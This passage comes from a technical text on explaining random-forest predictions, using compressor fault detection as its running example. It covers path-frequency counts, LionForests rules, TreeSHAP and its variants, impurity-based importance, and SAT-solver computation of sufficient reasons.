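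Finally, a high count doesn't necessarily mean a large influence. The program counts every occurrence of a feature, so three tests of the same feature on one path count three times. Each signal also has up to 24 versions among the 336 features, which can split its count. If 48 tests of a pressure signal are spread evenly over 24 versions, each version has a count of two, and a single version of the current that occurs ten times ranks above them all. The summary of sensors elsewhere in the text groups the versions together, but it describes the model, not the prediction. Chance also affects the counts. If each leaf can split on only 50 randomly chosen features out of the 336, even the best feature is available at only about 15% of leaves.

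### Is it a "causal pattern"?

García-Méndez and colleagues write that their procedure analyses the "causal pattern" of a failure. They link the oil leak to high airflow, high values of a signal for pressure above 10.2 bar, and a broader wave in the motor current. They link the air dryer leak to high oil temperature, high compressor pressure and a broader wave in the tank pressure.

These lists can't establish causes. They come from a count that leaves out low readings and doesn't check the votes, so they may not even identify what determined the forest's label. The data are also too limited, because each failure type occurred once and its thousands of samples describe a single event. The oil leak began at the end of May and the air leaks in February and March, so a signal that changes with the weather could perfectly separate the oil leak from the air leaks without contributing to either.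 To support a causal claim, the engineers would need repeated failures of each type, or a test in which they changed a suspected cause and observed the result.

The abstract states that the explanations "effectively reflect the decision-making process", but the experiments measure only predictive performance and speed. They don't test whether changing the listed features would change the forest's label, or whether maintenance staff find faults sooner with the text. García-Méndez and colleagues plan to collect productivity data from the operator.

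"Signals that were often above a tree's threshold" would be an accurate name for the lists.

### How frequent features can still help

An engineer may not need an exact account of the vote. When an alarm goes off, it is quicker to start with a list of five features from a few sensors than with 16 signals, and the Porto dashboard plots the signals so that the engineer can inspect them. If nearly all the trees vote "fault", the trees that voted otherwise add few features to the list. The list is most useful for clear alarms that involve high readings, and least useful for close votes and "normal" predictions.

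Path counting also has a theoretical defence, although it requires a more careful count. Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2025), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, record each feature with its direction, so "high pressure" and "low pressure" are different items. They count a feature only at its first appearance on a path, and only if the split reduced the variation in the outcomes by at least a set amount. They then look for sets of items that often occur together.

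A set has to pass two tests. The global test is based on a random walk down a random tree, turning left or right with equal probability at each node. If D is the probability that a set of s items appears on such a walk, then 2ˢ · D must be close to 1. The factor 2ˢ makes sets of different sizes comparable, because the walk has to take the required turn s times. If a set and a smaller set within it both pass, the method keeps the smaller one. The local test requires the set to appear on the example's own path in nearly all the trees.

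Suppose half the trees in a forest test the oil temperature first and then, if the oil is hot, the pressure. The other half test the pressure first and then, if it is low, the temperature. Every tree predicts a fault only when the oil is hot and the pressure is low. A random walk meets "hot oil" with probability 1/2 in the trees that start with temperature and 1/4 in the others, so D = 3/8 and the score is 2 × 3/8 = 0.75. The pair "hot oil, low pressure" has D = 1/4 in every tree, so its score is 4 × 1/4 = 1. With a cut-off of 0.9, only the pair passes. For a compressor at 86 °C and 6.2 bar, every path contains the pair, so the method reports it. At 86 °C and 8 bar, no path contains the pair, so the method reports nothing.

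Vuk and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method finds the features and interactions that truly drive the outcome for a given example. The proof assumes that the expected outcome is a sum of terms such as

β · 1[temperature > 80] · 1[pressure ≤ 7],

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and β is the size of the effect. It also assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution, which rules out concept drift. The result is about the process that generated the data, so it doesn't show that the reported set determined a particular forest's vote. It is good evidence that path frequencies carry information, but it doesn't cover the Porto count, which drops half the directions and all the combinations.

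### Repairs

The easiest repair is to keep the information the program already has when it follows a path. For each tree, it can store the vote, the voting weight, and the tests with their directions and thresholds. In the three-tree forest, when only the current is high, the display could then give an exact account of the vote: "Two trees voted normal (pressure at most 9 bar; oil at most 80 °C). One voted fault (current above 6 A)."

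Explaining a forest of 50 deep trees requires a summary of their paths. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) describes one that keeps two scores per feature, one for trees that agree with the forest and one for trees that disagree. Each time a path tests a feature, the method adds the node's impurity (how mixed its classes are) to the matching score. In the example above, pressure and temperature would receive scores for "normal" and current a score for "fault". The scores show the disagreement between trees but still omit thresholds and combinations. Impurity also doesn't measure how much a test helped, since a useless test at a very mixed node would score highly.

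Another option is to group similar trees, which would suit a dashboard like the one for disinformation, where users otherwise have to choose among many trees. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) notes that people can compare a few trees quite easily but struggle with more trees and features. Its system clusters trees by their predictions and rules, summarizes each cluster and lets the user open individual trees.

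A rule that holds for the whole forest has to combine paths. *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2021) describes LionForests, a method that does this for forests trained on stored data. If 89 of 100 trees vote for a class, LionForests selects at least 51 of their paths and, for each feature, keeps only the range of values that satisfies all of them. As long as an example stays within these ranges, the selected trees can't change their votes, so the forest's label stays the same. For the three-tree forest with high pressure and temperature, LionForests would combine the paths of trees A and B into the correct rule "pressure above 9 bar and oil above 80 °C: fault".

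This makes the rules longer and narrower. In one 50-tree forest that detects forged banknotes, 38 paths tested the same feature, and their ranges overlapped only between 0.21 and 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. LionForests therefore tries to choose paths that share features and have wide ranges. For one prediction about a person's income, this cut the rule from eleven conditions to four.

Mollas and colleagues compared the rules with those of two other methods, CHIRPS and Anchors. CHIRPS looks for frequent patterns in the paths of trees that voted for the predicted class, while Anchors treats the forest as a black box.

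| Method | Average number of conditions | Share of examples a rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| LionForests | 7.66 | 1.26% |
| Anchors | 3.49 | 14.79% |
| CHIRPS | 2.53 | 29.52% |

The shorter rules didn't always guarantee the forest's prediction. For one banknote, CHIRPS and Anchors each gave a rule with a single condition, on the variance feature. When Mollas and colleagues altered another feature and left the variance unchanged, the forest's prediction changed from fake to real. The LionForests rule included a condition on the altered feature.

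A developer would have to adapt LionForests before using it with an adaptive random forest. If the trees' votes have different weights, the selected trees need more than half of the total weight, not just more than half of the votes. Each leaf must also predict its majority class, as it must in a single tree for the path to work as a rule.

With more than two classes, as in Porto, the rule may also need paths from trees that voted for other classes. Suppose 100 trees split 45, 35 and 20 between three classes. If the rule fixed only the 45 winning votes, the other 55 trees could all vote for the same losing class and outvote them. LionForests therefore keeps 91 paths: all 45 for the winner, all 35 for the runner-up and 11 of the other 20. Even if the remaining nine trees switched to the runner-up, it would have only 44 votes.

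## Scoring features in a forest with Shapley values and importance measures

A rule that combines paths shows which readings guarantee a forest's label, but not how much each one contributed. Feature scores are meant to measure that contribution. A list such as "temperature +0.48, pressure +0.35" is quick to read, whatever the size of the forest, but it is easy to misread because different calculations produce such lists and can rank different features first.

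### The Shapley value

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for one example and its average output. Imagine revealing the example's features one at a time and noting how the expected output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders:

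φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

The compressor tree gives a fault score of 0.9 to a compressor at 86 °C and 6.2 bar. If neither reading is known, the expected score is the overall fault rate, 70/1,075 = 0.065. If only the temperature is known, the expected score is the fault rate among hot compressors, 60/125 = 0.48. If only the pressure is known, the compressor could take either branch of the temperature test. The cool branch holds 88.4% of the examples and has a score of 0.011, while the hot branch holds 11.6% and leads to 0.9, so the expected score is their weighted average, 0.114.

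Revealing the temperature raises the score by 0.415 if it comes first and by 0.786 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.60. Revealing the pressure adds 0.049 if it comes first and 0.420 if it comes second, which averages to 0.23. The two values account for the whole rise from 0.065 to 0.9. The motor current has a value of zero because the tree never tests it.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, favour Shapley values because they are consistent, meaning that a feature's Shapley value never falls when the model changes to give that feature more influence. They also asked 34 people to divide the credit between a fever and a cough that together raise a patient's risk of disease. The most common answer was an even split, which matches the Shapley values. This result is evidence that Shapley values are plausible,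 but it does not show that they are faithful to the model.

### How TreeSHAP works

M features have 2ᴹ subsets, so applying the formula directly soon becomes impossible. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, computes the same values in one pass through each tree. It can do this because only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether an example reaches it.

For each feature on the path, the algorithm keeps two numbers. The first, used when the feature is known, is 1 if the example passes all the path's tests on that feature and 0 otherwise. The second, used when the feature is unknown, is the share of training examples that took those branches. The algorithm also tracks how much weight reaches the leaf from sets of each size, because the formula weights sets by size. At the leaf, it uses these totals to calculate how much to add to each feature's score.

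For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the work grows in proportion to T · L · D². With 100 trees, 128 leaves, a depth of seven and 30 features, that is about 630,000 units of work, compared with 14 trillion for the direct method. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a faster version that is also exact.

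TreeSHAP can treat each tree separately because a feature's Shapley value for a sum of trees is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees. If a forest averages its trees' outputs, a feature's score for the forest is the average of its scores for the trees.

### Two ways to handle an unknown reading

The calculation above is "path-dependent" TreeSHAP, which handles unknown readings using the training proportions. When the pressure is unknown, it gives a hot compressor a 40% chance of low pressure, because 50 of the 125 hot training examples had low pressure. The "interventional" version takes unknown readings from a background sample, whether or not they are plausible alongside the known ones.

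Suppose the background sample is the tree's 1,075 training examples, and 75 of them, or 7%, have low pressure. With the pressure unknown, the hot compressor's expected score is 0.07 × 0.9 + 0.93 × 0.2 = 0.249 instead of 0.48.

| Treatment of unknown readings | Temperature | Pressure | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training proportions | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Background data | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0 |

The first treatment gives temperature some of the credit for low pressure, because hot compressors in the data often have low pressure. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) summarises the usual distinction by describing training proportions as "true to the data" and background data as "true to the model".

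*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that path-dependent Shapley values need not reflect the real conditional distribution, however much data there is. These values also depend on how the tree arranges its tests.

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features, where the output is 10 if both are low or both are high, and −5 otherwise. Two trees make identical predictions, but one tests the first feature at the root and the other tests the second. For the same input, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the first feature +4.25 in one tree and −1.25 in the other. The value computed with background data is 1.5 in both.

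Filom and colleagues describe two equivalent trees whose splits separate the data almost equally well, so training has little basis for choosing between them. For at least 27% of examples, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first in each tree.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives zero to a feature that no tree tests, but it can give credit to a feature that is tested and never affects the prediction. Suppose a tree tests the motor current at the root and then, in both branches, predicts "fault" (1) if the oil is hot and "normal" (0) if it isn't. Half of the examples have high current. Of these, 80% have hot oil, compared with 20% of the others. For a compressor with high current and hot oil, learning the current before the oil temperature raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8, and learning it afterwards changes nothing. The current's value is the average of these two changes,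 0.15. TreeSHAP with background data correctly gives it zero.

To explain what a model computed, a developer should therefore use background data. Some of the resulting combinations of feature values may be physically impossible, in which case the scores depend partly on how the forest behaves where it had no training data. A larger background sample makes the estimate more accurate but slower to compute. Filom and colleagues cite a recommended size of 100 to 1,000 examples. The developer should also record which version of Shapley values the software used, because, as Liu and colleagues note, the popular packages XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent one.

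### The forest's score or its label

In the three-tree forest from the previous section, each tree votes "fault" if its one reading is high, and the majority decides. Suppose the readings are independent and each is high half the time. For a compressor with high pressure, high temperature and low current, the Shapley values are:

| Output explained | Pressure | Temperature | Current | Rise from the average output |
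|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vote | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/6 | from 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Final label (fault = 1) | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | from 1/2 to 1 |

Each tree supplies a third of the averaged vote, so learning that its reading is high raises the tree's expected contribution from 1/6 to 1/3, whatever else is known. The effect on the label depends on the order in which the readings are learned. High pressure raises the probability of a fault label by 1/4 if it is learned first or second, and by 1/2 if it is learned last, when one of the other readings is high and the other is low. The average over all orders is 1/3. Low current lowers the probability by 1/4 if it is learned first or second, but has no effect if it is learned last, because the two high readings already determine the label.

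Both rows are correct, but only the second describes the alarm. An adaptive random forest weights its trees' votes, which can make the difference larger. Suppose the pressure tree has a weight of 0.95 and the other two have 0.45 and 0.40. The pressure tree then always outvotes the other two, so pressure gets 1/2 for the label and the other readings get zero. For the weighted vote, temperature still gets 0.125, although it had no effect on the alarm.

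The choice of output also explains why published results can seem to disagree about whether Shapley values are easy to compute. TreeSHAP is fast because it can add up scores from separate trees, which works when the forest's output is a sum or an average. This no longer works when the forest turns the sum into a label, because the effect of one tree's vote then depends on all the others. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that interventional values take polynomial time for summed tree outputs but are computationally hard for voted labels.

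The number of trees is what makes the label's Shapley values hard to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) proves that they remain hard to compute even if every tree is small, but take polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed and the features are independent. The running time of the paper's method can grow with the number of ways to choose one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 128 leaves each allow about two million combinations, and ten such trees allow about 10²¹.

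With few features, a developer can avoid this problem by running the whole forest on every set of features. Eight readings form 256 sets, so with 100 background examples, computing the label's Shapley values requires at most 25,600 forest predictions.

### Impurity-based importance

An older measure credits each feature with the impurity that its splits remove. For every node t that tests feature i, it adds

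(Nₜ / N) · (impurity before the split − average impurity after it),

where Nₜ is the number of examples that reached the node and N is the number that the tree has seen. For a forest, the measure averages over the trees. It describes how useful the splits were in training, so it is a global measure and has no sign.

With entropy as the impurity, the temperature split in the compressor tree scores 0.157. The pressure split reduces entropy by 0.378, but only 125 of the 1,075 examples reach it, so it scores 0.044.

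Hoeffding trees can distort this weighting. *Decision tree-based Feature Ranking in Concept Drifting Data Streams* (Karax, Malucelli and Barddal, 2019) points out that Nₜ is often the count at the moment of the split, which is about the same for every node. If both splits in the compressor tree had equal weight, pressure would appear more than twice as important as temperature. Near-ties can increase the distortion, because a leaf that splits only under the tie rule has a higher count than one where the best split is clear.

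Karax and colleagues replace Nₜ/N with a factor that falls from 1 at the root towards 0 at the deepest leaves. They tested it on Hoeffding trees and adaptive random forests, using artificial streams with 200 features, of which only two or three mattered at any time. The scores identified all but one of the relevant features. But depth is a poor substitute for the number of examples that reach a node. In the compressor tree, the pressure split would get a factor of 1/2 although only 12% of examples reach it, and pressure would still rank first. A counter at each internal node would solve the problem with little overhead.

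Impurity also favours features with many values, because they offer more chances to separate the classes by luck. If a categorical feature with k values has nothing to do with the c classes, splitting n examples into one branch per value still produces an average information gain of about

(k − 1)(c − 1) / (2n ln 2).

With two classes and 200 examples, a useless yes-or-no feature has a gain of about 0.004, while a useless feature with 20 values has a gain of about 0.07. A serial number that is different for every example would appear to separate the classes perfectly. Numerical features have a similar advantage because the algorithm picks the best of many thresholds.

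The Hoeffding bound blocks many such splits at first, but the tie rule can allow them later. After 3,400 examples, the useless 20-value feature has a gain of only about 0.004, still 19 times that of the useless yes-or-no feature. The bias may have affected Karax and colleagues' results on flight data, where the highest-ranked features were the departure and arrival airports, which each have one value per airport.

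One correction, the gain ratio, divides the gain by the entropy of the split, which is high when a split creates many branches. It can overcorrect by favouring splits that separate off a tiny group. Another correction measures how much each split reduces prediction error on examples the tree hasn't learned from yet, which test-then-train evaluation already supplies. A split on noise then scores about zero or less. Permutation importance also uses new examples. It shuffles one feature's values among them and measures how much the forest's error rises. But when features are correlated, shuffling creates the same unrealistic combinations as background data.

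Even without noise, impurity can rank features wrongly. In one of Lundberg and colleagues' examples, a model adds 80 points of risk if a patient has both a fever and a cough. A second model also adds 10 points whenever the patient has a cough. The cough matters more in the second model, so its tree tests for cough first, but the cough's share of the total impurity reduction falls from 67% to 44%, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

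### Applying TreeSHAP to a Hoeffding forest

TreeSHAP assumes a tree with threshold tests and a fixed output at each leaf. A forest of Hoeffding trees may not meet these conditions.

| Part of the forest | What TreeSHAP needs | If the forest lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | A fixed output for every example that arrives | Use majority-class leaves or leaves that output class shares |
| Splits | Two-way threshold tests that send each example down one branch | Adapt the algorithm to splits with more branches |
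| Nodes | A count of the training examples that passed through | Add counters, or use background data |
| Votes | A sum with known weights | Scale each tree's values by its share of the total weight |

Naive Bayes leaves are the most serious problem. In the earlier vibration example, TreeSHAP would assign vibration a value of zero, although that reading decided the label. With adaptive leaves, a forest that meets the condition may later stop meeting it. Soft Hoeffding trees violate the condition on splits instead.

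Even when the software stores the counts, they may cover different periods in different trees. An adaptive random forest replaces its trees at different times, so one tree's proportions may cover a year and another's a week. Path-dependent values would then compare the same compressor with a different average in each tree. A single background sample of recent examples gives all the trees the same reference. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023), which updates importance scores continuously, keeps such a sample by replacing a randomly chosen old example with each new one.

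We can catch several of these mistakes by checking that the Shapley values plus the average output equal the output that the forest gave. If they don't, the program may have ignored the voting weights, misread the leaves or explained a later version of the forest. Passing the check doesn't prove that the scores are faithful, since the path-dependent scores that changed with the tree's layout also add up correctly.

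### Uses on streams

*Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) scores features in adaptive random forests from River, a Python toolkit for stream learning. It uses a general method that treats the forest as a black box, rather than TreeSHAP. The method took 61 seconds for three features and 2,982 seconds for eight, with 100 trees and 1,000 predictions to explain.

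Features can also be scored with an impurity measure that covers only the nodes on each example's paths. On mobile network data, with ten trees, the Shapley scores took 1,488 seconds to compute and the impurity scores took 9. The two methods ranked the top features in the same order for only 9% of predictions on that data, compared with 39% on electricity data and 20% on weather data.

Belkhiter and colleagues treat the Shapley ranking as the truth, so these figures measure agreement with that ranking, not faithfulness. The researchers also drop the signs of the Shapley values. Without the signs, the low current in the three-tree forest would look as important to the averaged vote as the two readings that raised the vote.

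To save time, the DAFI system computes Shapley values only when the feature distribution has shifted and uses impurity otherwise. On the network data, it took 45% as long as computing Shapley values for every prediction, and it ranked the features in the same order as Shapley values for 40% of predictions. This is a weak result, because the order matches automatically whenever DAFI uses Shapley values. If all Shapley calculations took equally long, using them for a random 45% of predictions would match the order for about 50%. This comparison is rough because the number of features grew during the test, but it provides no evidence that detecting drift helped DAFI choose when to compute Shapley values.

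Other researchers use TreeSHAP to manage models rather than to explain them to people. *Explainable Adaptive Tree-based Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) combines it with drift detection to choose between forecasting models. Saadallah's *Online Explainable Ensemble of Tree Models Pruning for Time Series Forecasting* uses it to remove trees from an ensemble as the series changes.

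TreeSHAP is less suitable for detecting drift. In *FMMO* (2026), adding noise to the features of two data sets did not change TreeSHAP's feature rankings for random forests, although other tests changed the rankings substantially. Stable rankings don't mean the explanation is wrong, because a model that hasn't changed may still use its features the same way when the data shift.

### Objections to Shapley explanations

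Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, point out that the Shapley values of a single model are "far from unique". They are unique only once someone has chosen which output to explain and how to treat unknown features. This is a good reason to report both choices, but not to reject the method, because each set of values is correct for the question those choices define.

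Liu and colleagues object that a Shapley value merges a feature's own effect with its interactions. In the compressor example, pressure has a Shapley value of 0.35 when computed with background data. Low pressure alone adds 0.05, and the other 0.30 is half of its interaction with hot oil. A reader who sees only the 0.35 can't tell that low pressure matters to this tree only when the oil is hot.

Lundberg and colleagues also define SHAP interaction values, which list each pair's joint effect separately but take about M times as long to compute as SHAP values for M features. Liu and colleagues' FastPD algorithm separates the effects of single features, pairs and larger groups. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) takes a similar approach for correlated features. These decompositions are more complete than a list of Shapley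 values, but a forest with many interactions may have too many terms to read.

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make the more basic objection that Shapley values can conflict with sufficient reasons. In the three-tree forest, high pressure and high temperature guarantee the fault label. No minimal sufficient reason includes the current, yet the current's Shapley value for the label is −1/6.

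A feature that belongs to a minimal sufficient reason can also get a Shapley value of zero. Suppose a tree predicts a fault when the intake valve is open and either the oil is hot or the current is high, and also when the valve is closed, the current is high and the oil is not hot. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the others. For a compressor with an open valve, hot oil and high current, "open valve and hot oil" is a minimal sufficient reason for the label, but the oil temperature's Shapley value is zero. Learning that the oil is hot raises the probability that the tree predicts a fault by 1/4 if only the valve is known, lowers it by 1/4 if only the current is known, and doesn't change it if neither or both are known.

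Shapley values can be defended on the grounds that the two explanations answer different questions, since only a Shapley value compares the example with an average one. Low current does make a fault label less likely when the other readings are unknown, so the score of −1/6 is correct for the forest. In the valve example, temperature's score of zero hides its interactions, which have values of +1/8 with the valve and −1/8 with the current. The objection does hold against reading a zero as "this reading played no part", and against dropping low-scoring features and expecting the remaining ones to guarantee the label.

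## Computing forest explanations that are guaranteed to hold

A Shapley value measures how much a reading contributed to a forest's output, but it doesn't show which readings would have been enough to cause the alarm. A sufficient reason identifies a set of readings that would have been enough. LionForests combines the paths of a majority of trees into rules whose conditions are guaranteed to be enough for the forest's label, though some of those conditions may be unnecessary. Removing every unnecessary condition takes far more computation for a forest than for a single tree.

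### Why the vote makes a reason hard to check

For one tree with majority-class leaves, a program checks a proposed reason by searching for a leaf with a different label that readings matching the reason can still reach. In a forest, one changed vote may not change the prediction, so the program has to check whether enough trees could change their votes on the same set of readings.

Suppose a forest has three trees with equal votes:

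- Tree A votes "fault" if the oil is above 80 °C.
- Tree B votes "fault" if the motor current is above 6 A.
- Tree C votes "fault" if the oil is above 80 °C and the current is 6 A or below.

For a compressor with an oil temperature of 86 °C and a current of 7 A, trees A and B outvote tree C, and the forest predicts a fault. Hot oil alone guarantees this prediction. It fixes tree A's vote as "fault", and trees B and C can each vote "normal" at some currents but never at the same one. A program that checked the trees one at a time would find only one guaranteed vote out of three and wrongly conclude that hot oil isn't a sufficient reason.

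The most direct complete check goes through every combination of one leaf from each tree. For each combination, it tests whether any example could reach all those leaves and which label would win. With 20 leaves per tree, three trees have 20³ = 8,000 combinations. Ten trees have about 10¹³, which would take almost three hours to check at a billion per second. Fifty trees have about 10⁶⁵, too many for any computer to check.

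### How much harder forests are in the worst case

A better method might avoid most of these combinations, but complexity theory gives limits on how well any method can do in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues compare one tree with a forest on several tasks in their 2025 paper on ensembles.

| Task | One tree | Forest | Forest with a fixed number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a proposed reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial |
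| Find the fewest features that could change the label | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-hard |
| Count the inputs that fit a reason and keep the label | polynomial | #P-complete | polynomial |

"Polynomial" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and coNP contains those in which every "no" has such a proof. Checking a reason belongs to coNP because a single counterexample, a set of readings that fits the reason but gets another label, refutes it. To confirm the reason, the program has to rule out every counterexample.

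A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems. A problem is "NP-hard" if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Σ₂ᵖ is one level higher. A "yes" answer still has a short proof, but checking that proof is a coNP problem. For a smallest reason, the proof is a small set of features, and checking it means showing that the set has no counterexample. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) had already stated this result, but Bassan and colleagues found a gap in its proof and supplied a new proof. The last class, #P, covers counting the solutions to a problem instead of finding one.

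The problem stays hard even when the trees are small, as a construction in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) helps to show. It starts with n conditions joined by "or", such as "(hot oil and low pressure) or (cool oil and high current) or …". Each condition gets one tree that votes "fault" if the condition holds, and another n − 1 trees always vote "fault". The forest has 2n − 1 trees and predicts a fault exactly when at least one condition holds. Checking that it predicts a fault for all readings therefore means checking that the whole formula is always true. This is coNP-complete even if each condition has only three parts, so trees with three tests each are enough to make the problem hard.

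Limiting the number of trees does help because it limits the number of leaf combinations, as it does for the label's Shapley values. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Five trees with 32 leaves each have about 34 million leaf combinations, while 20 trees with eight leaves each have about 10¹⁸, although both forests have 160 leaves. Finding a smallest reason remains NP-hard because it is NP-hard even for a single tree. Finding a minimal reason, from which no feature can be dropped, takes polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed.

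### Using a SAT solver

Worst-case results don't show how long a typical forest takes. Izza and Marques-Silva use a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of "true" and "false" makes a logical formula true. To check a reason, their method builds a formula that describes a counterexample:

1. Collect all the thresholds that the forest uses for each feature. They divide the feature's range into intervals, and each interval gets a true-or-false variable.
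2. For every path in every tree, add the rule that an example satisfying the path's tests gives that tree's vote to the leaf's class.
3. Require a class other than the predicted one to win the vote.
4. Fix the features in the proposed reason to the example's own intervals, and run the solver.

Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample, and the reason holds if the solver proves that none exists. In the three-tree forest with hot oil fixed, a "normal" label would need trees B and C to vote "normal", which requires a current both at most 6 A and above 6 A. The solver finds this contradiction without trying any particular current.

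The program finds a minimal reason by the same procedure as for a single tree, but uses the solver for each check. The procedure needs about as many checks as there are features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, still cites this 2021 encoding as the scalable method for random forests.

Izza and Marques-Silva tested it on 32 data sets, using forests of 100 trees with depths between three and eight. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the average time per explanation was below one second for all but three data sets. The table shows five of the data sets. Of the three slowest, it includes the one with the largest forest and the one with the longest single run.

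| Data set | Features | Classes | Nodes in the forest | Features in a reason | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 2 | 2,772 | 2 | 0.02 s | 0.03 s |
| Shuttle | 9 | 7 | 1,460 | 2 | 0.14 s | 0.34 s |
| Spam email | 57 | 2 | 4,614 | 18 | 0.11 s | 0.50 s |
| Letters | 16 | 26 | 44,304 | 8 | 1.61 s | 6.91 s |
| Karhunen (handwritten digits) | 64 | 10 | 6,198 | 35 | 2.78 s | 14.64 s |

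Each solver run that finds a counterexample keeps one feature, so the lengths in the fifth column come from the average number of such runs.

The digit forest has about 31 leaves per tree and up to 10¹⁵⁰ leaf combinations, but the solver took less than three seconds on average. When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, modern solvers add a rule that excludes every other assignment with the same flaw, which lets them avoid most of the search. Real forests are also far more regular than the formulas used in the hardness proofs. Some cases could still be slow, so a monitoring system that uses a solver needs a time limit and something else to display when the solver reaches it.

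The forests in the experiment counted each tree's vote equally. The scikit-learn toolkit averages the trees' class probabilities instead, so Izza and Marques-Silva changed its forest to use a plain majority vote. A reason computed for the modified forest may not hold for the original. For an adaptive random forest, the constraint in step 3 has to add up the trees' voting weights, and naive Bayes leaves would need a different encoding.

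### Guaranteed reasons can be long

A reason with 35 features is correct but of little use to an engineer. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) measures this problem in random forests using a tool called PyXAI. A "direct" reason joins the paths from all the trees that voted for the predicted class. PyXAI treats each threshold test as a condition, so one feature may appear in several conditions.

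| Data set | Conditions in a direct reason | Conditions in a sufficient reason | Time for the sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 107.5 | 18.8 | 0.81 s |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 146.6 | 33.2 | 1.45 s |
| Census | 241.6 | 10.8 | 15.70 s |

On the income data, Anchors produced rules with about three conditions, which had a precision of 99% and covered 36% of the examples, while the sufficient reasons covered 3%. The short rule is the better explanation for someone who wants a rough idea of how the forest behaves. The guarantee matters more when someone will rely on the rule in an unusual case, such as when a safety reviewer has to establish that no combination of other readings could cancel an alarm.

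Searching for a smallest reason is rarely practical. With a limit of ten minutes per example, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues found smallest reasons for only ten examples, all from one of their 15 data sets. They suggest using "majoritary" reasons instead. Such a reason guarantees the votes of more than half the trees, and dropping any feature would lose that majority. These reasons are fast to find because a program can check each tree separately, but they may contain needless features. In the three-tree forest above, the majoritary reason is "hot oil and high current", although hot oil is enough.

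In the experiments, majoritary reasons were usually slightly shorter than sufficient ones, which seems to contradict this. But the comparison favoured majoritary reasons, because the researchers kept the shortest of 50 for each example and computed only one sufficient reason.

Another way to shorten reasons is to accept a guarantee that holds with, say, 95% probability when the other features vary. This makes the search harder, even for one tree. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) explain in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that fixing another feature to the example's own value can lower the probability of keeping the label. This happens in the intake-valve tree from the discussion of Shapley values. For the compressor with an open valve, hot oil and high current, fixing the current keeps the "fault" label in 75% of cases, but also fixing the oil temperature reduces this to 50%. A procedure that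 frees one feature at a time can therefore stop at a set that still contains a smaller valid reason. Bassan, Huang and Katz give polynomial-time methods for global reasons, which preserve the label on average over a data set, but these don't explain a particular alarm.

### Compiling the forest first

*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) converts the forest once into a circuit, which a program can then use to quickly extract all the reasons for any prediction. A SAT solver has to start again for each prediction.

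The conversion relies on sorting the votes. If a program sorts three votes so that the "fault" votes come first, the second vote is "fault" exactly when most of the votes are. A circuit can sort with repeated comparisons, each of which takes two votes, a and b, and outputs "a or b" followed by "a and b". Replacing each vote with the formula for its tree gives a formula for the forest's label. Building this formula took at most 7.11 seconds for all the classes of a forest. Turning it into decision graphs that a program can query efficiently took between 0.5 and 3,155 seconds per class for forests of 9 to 100 trees.

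After that, listing the reasons was usually fast. A prediction from the 100-tree banknote forest had 1.09 sufficient reasons on average, and listing them took 0.1 milliseconds. But on radar data with 34 features, a forest of only 16 trees had 761 reasons per prediction, which took 77 seconds to list. Ji and Darwiche also calculated how many features would have to change to alter the label. The average was below two on every data set, so a contrastive reason will often be much easier to read than a sufficient one.

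### Replacing the forest with one tree

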